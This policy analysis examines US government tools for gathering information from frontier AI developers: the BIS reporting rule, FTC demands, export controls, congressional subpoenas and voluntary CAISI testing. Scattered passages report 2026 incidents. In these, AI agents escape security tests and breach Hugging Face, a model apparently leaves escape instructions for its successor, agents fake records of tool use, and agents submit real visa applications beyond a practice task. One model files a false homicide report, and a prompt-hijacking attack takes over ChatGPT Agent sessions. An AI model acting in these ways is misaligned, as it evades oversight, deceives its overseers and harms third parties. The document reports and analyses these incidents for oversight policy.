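BIS next tried to turn the survey into a permanent system. Its proposal, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required a company to notify BIS by email if it was conducting, or planned within six months to conduct, a training run above 10^26 operations. The same duty applied to acquiring or developing a large computing cluster. The thresholds differed somewhat from those in the order:

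| Trigger | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | BIS's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Network of a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no mention of a single data center |

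The rule counted every stage of training, including the later stages in which human feedback adjusts a model's behavior. It applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. American incorporation was therefore a reason that a developer had to answer, which is nearly the reverse of its effect in intelligence law, where it protects a developer from the NSA.

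Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. A developer that in March 2025 planned a large run for August would have had to include it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If BIS sent them on May 1, it would have had the answers by May 31, two months before the run began. The company had to correct an incomplete reply within 14 days. If BIS asked for clarification, the company had 7 days to provide it unless it got an extension.

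A company that stopped all reportable activity still had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, which made it harder to drop out of the system unnoticed. After that, it could stop filing until it had something new to report.

The rule required BIS to ask about the subjects in section 4.2 but let it ask about others too, since the questions "may not be limited to" those subjects. BIS also added a general category for safety, reliability and national security concerns. It could have asked, for example, how a developer used an unreleased model internally, which the order never mentioned. But the rule did not require a company to notify the government when a model escaped its test environment, so officials might have learned of the escape only if they happened to ask about such events in the next round of questions.

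BIS justified this by the needs of the defense industry. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would want to build frontier models into their products, so the government had to know whether American companies were producing suitable models and whether these were reliable and secure. The government also had to prepare for enemies who used such models to develop weapons. The law firm Covington observed on its blog, Inside Government Contracts, that the government might use companies' answers to choose models secure enough for defense work. The same report on weight security could therefore be used for both defense purchasing and safety oversight. This helps BIS's legal argument, because defense purchasing is close to the Act's original purpose.

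BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. The estimate leaves out the risk of a leak, which might worry a developer more than the paperwork.

### How long it takes to reach the threshold

The earlier figure of 39 days for 30,000 chips holds only if every chip always runs at peak speed. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic estimate uses peak speed multiplied by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve.

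Take 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

A cluster at the proposed reporting threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which would require 100,000 of the same chips. At 40% utilization, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

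| Chips | Theoretical maximum (operations a second) | Days to 10^26 at 40% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 145 |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 |
| 200,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 14 |

The 20,000-chip cluster is only a fifth of the reportable size, so BIS would have depended entirely on the developer's notice that it planned to pass 10^26 operations. The larger clusters would have been reportable, but a run on one could have finished before BIS heard of it. A developer that decided on a run on April 16 and started immediately would still have been training on July 15 if it had 20,000 chips. With 100,000, it would have finished in mid-May, two months before BIS first heard of the run. BIS would still have known about the cluster and could have asked what the owner was doing with it. Developers also usually plan their largest runs well ahead, so the six-month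 look-ahead would probably have caught most of them.

The order's threshold for biological models was far easier to reach. At the same utilization, 100 of these chips would pass 10^23 operations in 29 days. It therefore covered university laboratories and small companies, which may be why BIS wanted a separate survey for them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had to report under the proposal, did not object to mandatory reporting as such, and Bullock, who reviewed the public comments in October 2024, found no such objection from their competitors either. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for notices every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it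 solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

Anthropic's request for a six-month schedule would have widened the gap between notices, so that even the 145-day run on 20,000 chips could have started and finished between two of them. OpenAI's request for standard questions would have changed the system more. Standard questions are easier to answer and make it easier to compare companies, but they are unlikely to cover a new danger. The rule's main advantage over a fixed list was that BIS could ask about things nobody had anticipated.

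The companies' acceptance is decent evidence that the duties were bearable, but weaker evidence that the government would have learned much from the rule, because the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Bullock answers that BIS could have chosen the questions and enforced the deadlines. He also thought BIS would learn what to ask for by collecting and interpreting reports. That benefit would have taken years, longer than the program lasted.

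### The revocation in January 2025

Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration changed course, which it did. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other Biden administration actions. It also required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

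Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which dealt with AI alone. It required his advisers on science, AI and national security to identify any action taken under the 2023 order that might stand in the way of American AI dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If that took time, they had to grant companies every exemption the existing rules allowed.

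The administration explained itself in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which said the 2023 order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Republicans had been making related complaints for some time. At a hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Raimondo over her use of a wartime statute, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an opponent of the policy.

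The charge of excessive burden is not a very convincing criticism of section 4.2. The fact sheet addresses the whole 2023 order, which ran to more than 100 pages and covered much besides reporting, and does not give a cost for the reports. The best available figure is BIS's 5,000 hours, which is trivial for companies of this size. A more serious worry is that the reports would lead to stricter controls later, once officials had the information to justify them. Supporters of the rule hoped for something similar. Bullock, for example, called it an important first step in regulating frontier models.

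The proposed rule seems never to have taken effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's tracker of AI laws, lists it as not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. After January 2025, BIS no longer had the presidential instruction behind the rule and was under orders to remove obstacles to AI development. BIS does not appear to have published a notice formally withdrawing the rule.

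What happened to the survey answers is also unknown. Neither of Trump's orders told Commerce to destroy them, so it may still have them. Section 705's confidentiality rule would still protect them because it comes from the statute rather than the 2023 order. The answers date from early 2024 and describe companies' plans from before the models that worry officials today, so they would now be mostly of historical interest.

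Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not repeal section 705. Both of Trump's orders state that they do not impair authority that the law grants to a department, and Executive Order 14148 did not revoke Obama's delegation to Commerce. As long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, a president could instruct BIS to send frontier developers another survey, much as Biden did. The next president could cancel that instruction as quickly as Trump canceled Biden's. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers for access without compelling it, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in the one he revoked.

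## The case for regulators' general powers

President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order. But on September 14, 2026, he argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Some existing law supports him. Congress has given several agencies, and its own committees, powers to demand information from almost any company, and none of those powers depends on a definition of AI. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission used one of these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic.

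The powers differ in what officials have to show before using them, and in what they can do to a company that refuses.

| Power | What officials must show | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC study under section 6(b) | The questions concern the company's business, conduct or management | A court order, and a daily fine that starts 30 days after a warning |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Reason to believe the company has material relevant to a possible violation | A court order, then punishment for contempt |
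| Export controls | The item or activity falls under the export rules | No license; a subpoena; for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the transaction | Fines; for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison |
| Securities disclosure | A reasonable investor would probably consider the fact important | A subpoena or lawsuit, or a delay to the share sale |
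| Congressional subpoena | A subject within the committee's jurisdiction and a link to possible legislation | Prosecution for contempt, or a civil suit |

### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency require companies to file "annual or special reports" that answer its questions. It can use this power for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, as the FTC explained in September 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. In principle, the agency could therefore ask developers about their unreleased models without suspecting them of breaking the law. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies, but frontier developers are few enough that the FTC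 could stay below that number.

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe the investments and partnerships linking AI developers to cloud companies. The commissioners voted unanimously for the study and gave the companies 45 days to respond, according to ExecutiveGov. The FTC asked why the companies had made these deals, what governance and oversight rights the investors had obtained, and how the deals affected competition.

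The FTC's staff published a report on January 17, 2025, 358 days after the agency announced the orders. The report described how cloud companies had gained shares of developers' revenue, some influence over their decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had committed to spend much of the money the cloud companies invested on those companies' computing services. Outsiders had known about the partnerships but not most of their terms.

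The FTC had the companies' answers long before it published its report, so the 45-day deadline for responding is a better guide than the publication date to how quickly the government can get information, though companies often negotiate extensions. The study was about competition, but nothing in section 6(b) prevented the FTC from also asking how the developers protected their model weights.

The FTC uses civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to obtain documents, written answers or testimony when it suspects a violation. In AI cases, the relevant law is mostly the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A developer that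 advertised its safeguards while its logs recorded them failing could face a deception claim. The FTC would have a harder case against a developer that had promised nothing, so companies have some reason to promise less.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed an industry-wide investigation (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that formal demands for information could follow (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC issued demands two weeks later, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. According to CBS News, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

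Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the demands cover marketing materials, which would let investigators compare the companies' public claims with their internal records. Citing Curi's source, it reports that the FTC plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. FTC lawyers would take that testimony because the agency cannot send witnesses to Congress, although CBS News suggests that it can.

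A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which can add months. Constitutional limits rarely help a company at this stage, and judges generally enforce a demand that is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the investigation.

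Besides producing documents, the investigation could lead to a long-term settlement. FTC settlements over privacy and data security commonly last 20 years and require an outside assessor to examine the company every two years. A similar settlement with a frontier developer would give the government regular reports on the company's security, but only after the FTC had built a case strong enough to make it settle.

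The FTC must keep what it collects this way confidential. But it may share the material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it, and it can't cite confidentiality to withhold the material from congressional committees. A developer's documents could therefore reach the FBI more easily than CAISI, because CAISI doesn't enforce laws.

### Export controls

BIS, which sent developers the 2024 survey under section 705, also decides which sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country. An exporter that needs a license must tell BIS what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS generally has 90 days to decide the application or, if it is disputed, refer it to the President. It can also inspect exporters' records and subpoena witnesses to enforce the rules.

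The Institute for Law & AI explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." If BIS controlled a model's source code, a developer might need a license before an engineer on a temporary visa could work on it, and BIS would learn from the application who was working on what. The rules generally don't cover software that a company has published without restrictions, so this power is weakest for openly released models.

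No one needs to apply for a license until BIS controls the technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the largest closed models to the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now requires a license. It sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

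The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its Fable 5 model before releasing it. Within days of the release, reports claimed that users could override the model's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. On June 12, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the related, more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it shut off access worldwide. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The firm calls the order a cease-and-desist directive and discusses "is informed" letters in the same article, but it doesn't say the order was such a letter.

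Commerce let some vetted users back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators say the department and the company spent those eighteen days negotiating "outside of public view". They warn that even justified interventions can cause harm if officials use opaque or improvised standards.

Commerce probably learned a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards in those eighteen days, because a company whose main product is offline has a strong incentive to answer the government's questions. Neither side has published what Anthropic disclosed. Commerce's leverage came from stopping a product already on sale, and it would have had no comparable leverage over a model that Anthropic used only internally, with an all-American staff. The directive may have increased Anthropic's knowledge of its users more than Commerce's knowledge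 of Anthropic, because the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

### Cloud customers and emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest and demand records of those transactions. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI counts the act among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used it to propose a rule requiring American cloud computing providers to identify their customers.

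The rule would have made providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. A provider would also have had to report any foreign customer that used its computers to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the date the provider learned about it. Suppose a company in Singapore rented 20,000 chips in Oregon for the 145-day training run in the earlier example. If the provider knew the purpose from the start, Commerce would have heard about the run by the time it was about a tenth complete.

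Commerce would have learned almost nothing about an American developer renting the same chips, because the provider would have had no reason to report a customer that had shown it was American. Many frontier developers also train models on their own or their investors' machines. The rule was mainly a way to monitor foreign developers' use of American data centers, because the emergency statute covers only transactions with a foreign interest.

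Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which he left in place. His administration has since paid more attention to data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to address Chinese developers' use of restricted chips rented overseas, according to Lau and colleagues.

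### Securities disclosure

A developer preparing to list its shares must give investors a registration statement describing its business, finances and main risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually reviews a first draft in confidence and sends written questions after about a month. If a developer wrote that it could reliably contain its AI agents, the SEC's staff could ask how that claim was consistent with a recent escape. The developer must make its drafts public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

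An SEC rule adopted in July 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a developer's weights would almost certainly trigger this rule, since the weights are among the company's most valuable assets.

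Securities law is a poor way to learn about many of the most serious AI risks, because investors care about dangers to the public mainly when they might cost the company money. For example, a test showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not have to be reported as a cybersecurity incident, because nobody has breached the company's systems. The developer might mention the result only as a general risk, if at all. Securities law does give executives a strong reason to check that their public statements are true.

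### Congress

A congressional committee can demand documents and sworn testimony without suspecting that anyone has broken the law. But the majority party controls subpoenas, and Republicans held both chambers throughout 2026, so Democrats could only ask companies to cooperate.

On August 10, 2026, 29 House members led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI about AI agents that had escaped during security tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The letter, which Casar's office published, asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident to the public. Casar's office sent a similar letter to Anthropic. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights a question about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. The question was technically well aimed, but OpenAI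 had no legal duty to answer it. Stanciuc adds that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange for the companies' chief executives to testify under oath.

Democratic committee leaders also asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request included cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Even a committee with subpoena power would struggle to turn this request into a lasting duty, because a subpoena normally covers documents that already exist, so the committee would have to keep issuing new subpoenas.

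FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley was also leading an inquiry in September 2026 into how OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on September 30. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports testimony there from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies developers' models. Painter told senators that AI agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision, so companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

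Companies have sometimes told lawmakers about unreleased models voluntarily. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A September letter from advocacy groups to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), therefore somewhat overstates the problem in claiming that lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what these models can do. But the companies chose what to say, and staff had no way to make them say more.

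*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that this will change on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena power. A subpoena doesn't need the President's signature or 60 votes in the Senate, so it avoids the two main obstacles to a new AI law. Committees could obtain internal test results, emails about release decisions and the logs that OpenAI was asked to publish.

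Control of the Senate is especially useful for enforcing subpoenas. Prosecuting a company for contempt of Congress requires a vote of the full chamber and a willing Justice Department, and Trump's appointees will run that department until January 2029. But a 1978 statute lets the Senate sue a private company to enforce a subpoena without the department's help. The House can also go to court, but it has no equivalent statute. Either lawsuit could last months or longer, and a House subpoena expires when that Congress ends.

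The new majority has many other things to investigate. Most of the late-November statements that Hendrix and Jackson collected concern Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Several committees may therefore ask the same developer overlapping questions without any of them building much technical knowledge.

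### What general powers miss

These powers work better for investigating an event officials already know about than for discovering one. Stanciuc points out that the companies themselves disclosed the summer's escapes and no regulator had caught them. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from ten House members that FedScoop quotes. A regulator that had to wait for a complaint would have been slower still. The FTC sent its demands 76 days after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30.

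The agencies could do more to anticipate problems. Section 6(b) lets the FTC require annual as well as special reports, and the agency has used it for decades to collect yearly sales and advertising figures from the largest cigarette companies. It could similarly order frontier developers to report their incidents and most dangerous test results every few months. But the FTC has chosen to investigate past events instead, and even if the present chairman started a recurring order, a future one could just as easily drop it.

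A harder problem is that Congress wrote most of these powers for other purposes. In the earlier example, a San Francisco company has an unreleased model that can shut down parts of the power grid. The FTC would struggle to justify a civil investigative demand, because no consumer has used the model or heard any claims about it. BIS has no export to license, and the SEC has no listed company to question. Only a section 6(b) order or a congressional subpoena would clearly cover the test results, and officials would know to ask for them only because an acquaintance had tipped them off.

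The European Commission has a more direct route, because it does not first have to turn a safety concern into a question about consumers, exports or investors. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has empowered it to demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and to evaluate the models itself. It can fine a company that withholds the information up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

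American agencies also have few people who can interpret the evidence. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack, they had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents. MeriTalk reports that the two groups found successfully faked records of software use in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A lawyer reading such a transcript could easily conclude that an agent had run a command when it hadn't. The FTC's Office of Technology, created in 2023, is small, and most of the agency's investigators are lawyers or economists.

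Supporters can fairly reply that expertise is easier to find than legal authority. Courts can't enforce the voluntary agreements with CAISI, and the bills that would require incident reports have not passed. The FTC can already compel answers under section 6(b), though it wouldn't learn about a new escape within hours, and its questions would have to stay close to the companies' business and conduct. If it voted for an order in December 2026, it could have developers' first answers about weight security or internal testing by February, with specialists borrowed from CAISI to read them under the FTC's confidentiality rules.

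## The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary cooperation believe the government would learn more, and sooner, from companies that regard it as a partner. When a company receives an FTC demand, by contrast, its lawyers look for the narrowest truthful answer. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the industry works closely with the government and others. Some supporters also see no lawful alternative for now. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require tests of frontier models before release but could arrange voluntary ones through CAISI and CISA.

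### Partners and enforcers

If an answer can lead to a penalty, a company has reason to disclose only what the question covers, and perhaps to avoid running tests whose results it would have to hand over. The 2023 order had this weakness because developers had to report only the tests they had conducted. With the company's consent, a government tester can run its own tests, and on models better suited to testing. A released model will usually refuse to plan a cyberattack, so an outsider can't tell whether it has the ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A subpoena normally covers things that already exist, so officials would struggle to use one to make a company build such a version.

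NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described concrete security improvements resulting from work with CAISI and its British counterpart. In OpenAI's account, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Testers who combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model's instructions could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

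Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, likes to compare AI with aviation, where he says the country promoted the industry and its safety together (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Aviation offers a good example of leniency in exchange for candor. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. But this leniency doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the law requires airlines to report accidents. The voluntary reports are a valuable addition to compulsory ones, so the comparison gives little support to relying on cooperation alone.

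Supporters also argue that statutes become outdated quickly. The 2024 reporting proposal was based on training compute, but by 2026 officials were most worried about models' hacking skills, which compute predicts only roughly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, President Trump signed an order on such models in June, and officials finished the testing framework in August, while Congress passed nothing. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to suit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Voluntary agreements do offer this flexibility, but Congress could get much of it by putting the basic duty in a statute and letting an agency revise the details. The flexibility of voluntary agreements also makes testing easier to cut back, because a later Secretary could renegotiate them to cover less.

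Finally, supporters say that testing does not have to delay a release, because government testers can work while the company completes its own checks. The White House shortened the proposed preview period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the June order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a lobbying firm, called this a "minor win" for the tech industry.

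### The agreements with CAISI

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and invest in protecting unreleased model weights. The commitments did not give any agency a right to see a particular model.

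In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, signed more specific memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

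The May 2026 agreements brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the government can learn much more than it would from a company's summary of its own results.

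CAISI depends on companies to tell it that a model exists, and its count of evaluations doesn't include models that nobody offered it. NIST's announcement of the agreements covers testing, research and information-sharing in general terms, but doesn't mention advance notice of training runs, inspections of weight security or deadlines for incident reports. It is also unclear whether developers must offer models they plan to use only internally. The agreements therefore work best for measuring a model's capabilities shortly before its release.

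CAISI's position is also fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out its responsibilities, so a bigger budget might not give it the authority to do its job. In November 2026, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* put CAISI's current budget at $15 million a year, somewhat more than the Associated Press figure.

### Executive Order 14409

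Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the lead in designing a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Commerce, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. The text in the Federal Register sets out the process:

1. Agencies develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defense officials.
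3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on March 31 and to the public on April 30. The government could start testing on March 1, 60 days before the public release. But the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that granted access on March 30 would also meet its terms.

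The NSA's final say on coverage doesn't give it access to anything. If a developer never asks about a model, the Director may have nothing to run the benchmark on. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework. (CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.)

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority. It leaves their powers under other laws intact, including the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later. A company also couldn't sue to enforce the clause, since the order creates no enforceable rights.

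### The unpublished framework

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not say which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to CAISI's British partners, who test many of the same models.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had already argued that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. It points to events after the June 12 directive against Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but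 changed course at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

In a true licensing system, releasing a model without approval is illegal. The public record doesn't show that OpenAI would have broken a law by launching on June 26 as planned. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's main product offline, and it waited at least 12 days. The center is right about the practical effect, at least for this release. The delay also undercuts the promise that testing won't hold up releases.

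Such pressure also weakens the case for cooperation because companies are supposed to be more candid with officials who won't punish them. Anthropic previewed Fable 5 but was still subject to the June directive, so another developer could reasonably conclude that sharing early offers little protection. The secrecy makes this worse, since a company can't see how officials treated its competitors under the same framework. The center warns that an administration could name one political party a trusted partner and not the other, or hold back a model while a favored competitor released its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

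The center says a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and it wants Congress to provide that power along with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls for monitoring its models' abilities, form an internal team for the work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the team (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

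On December 3, the companies set the deadline for hiring auditors and agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor their models' alignment, so that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. According to CNA, each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review its compliance.

These controls should help companies know more about their own models. They would tell the government less, because the accord does not require anyone to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reports, as Delo notes. An auditor who finds a serious problem might report it only to the company's board. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither appears in the agreements CAISI announced in 2024 and May 2026.

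Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders more permanent access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice an unreleased model or a worrying log that a visiting tester would not know to request. But the evaluators would come from third parties, so the government would learn only what the terms of their access allowed them to share. It is also uncertain whether companies will keep such promises, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, already use the July attack on Hugging Face to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

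### "Not optional"

In October 2026 the administration began to sound less patient. Anthropic itself had reported several incidents to the government. In one, its agents were supposed to fill out a practice form, but when it failed to load, they found the real one and submitted visa applications to the State Department (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A model had also sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police.

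The Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

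The statement had no evident legal basis for a general reporting duty. No federal statute or regulation then required developers to report such incidents, and the Force isn't a regulator. RMF24 notes that the statement named no penalty. Clayton said on October 17 that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that developers were not already required to report.

The administration could still have punished a company that ignored the statement by asking the FTC to investigate, looking for an export rule to apply, or taking government business elsewhere. A company that did report had to tell the truth, because knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Silence is generally not a crime unless another law requires disclosure, so a developer that wanted to hide an escape was legally safer saying nothing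 than sending a misleading report.

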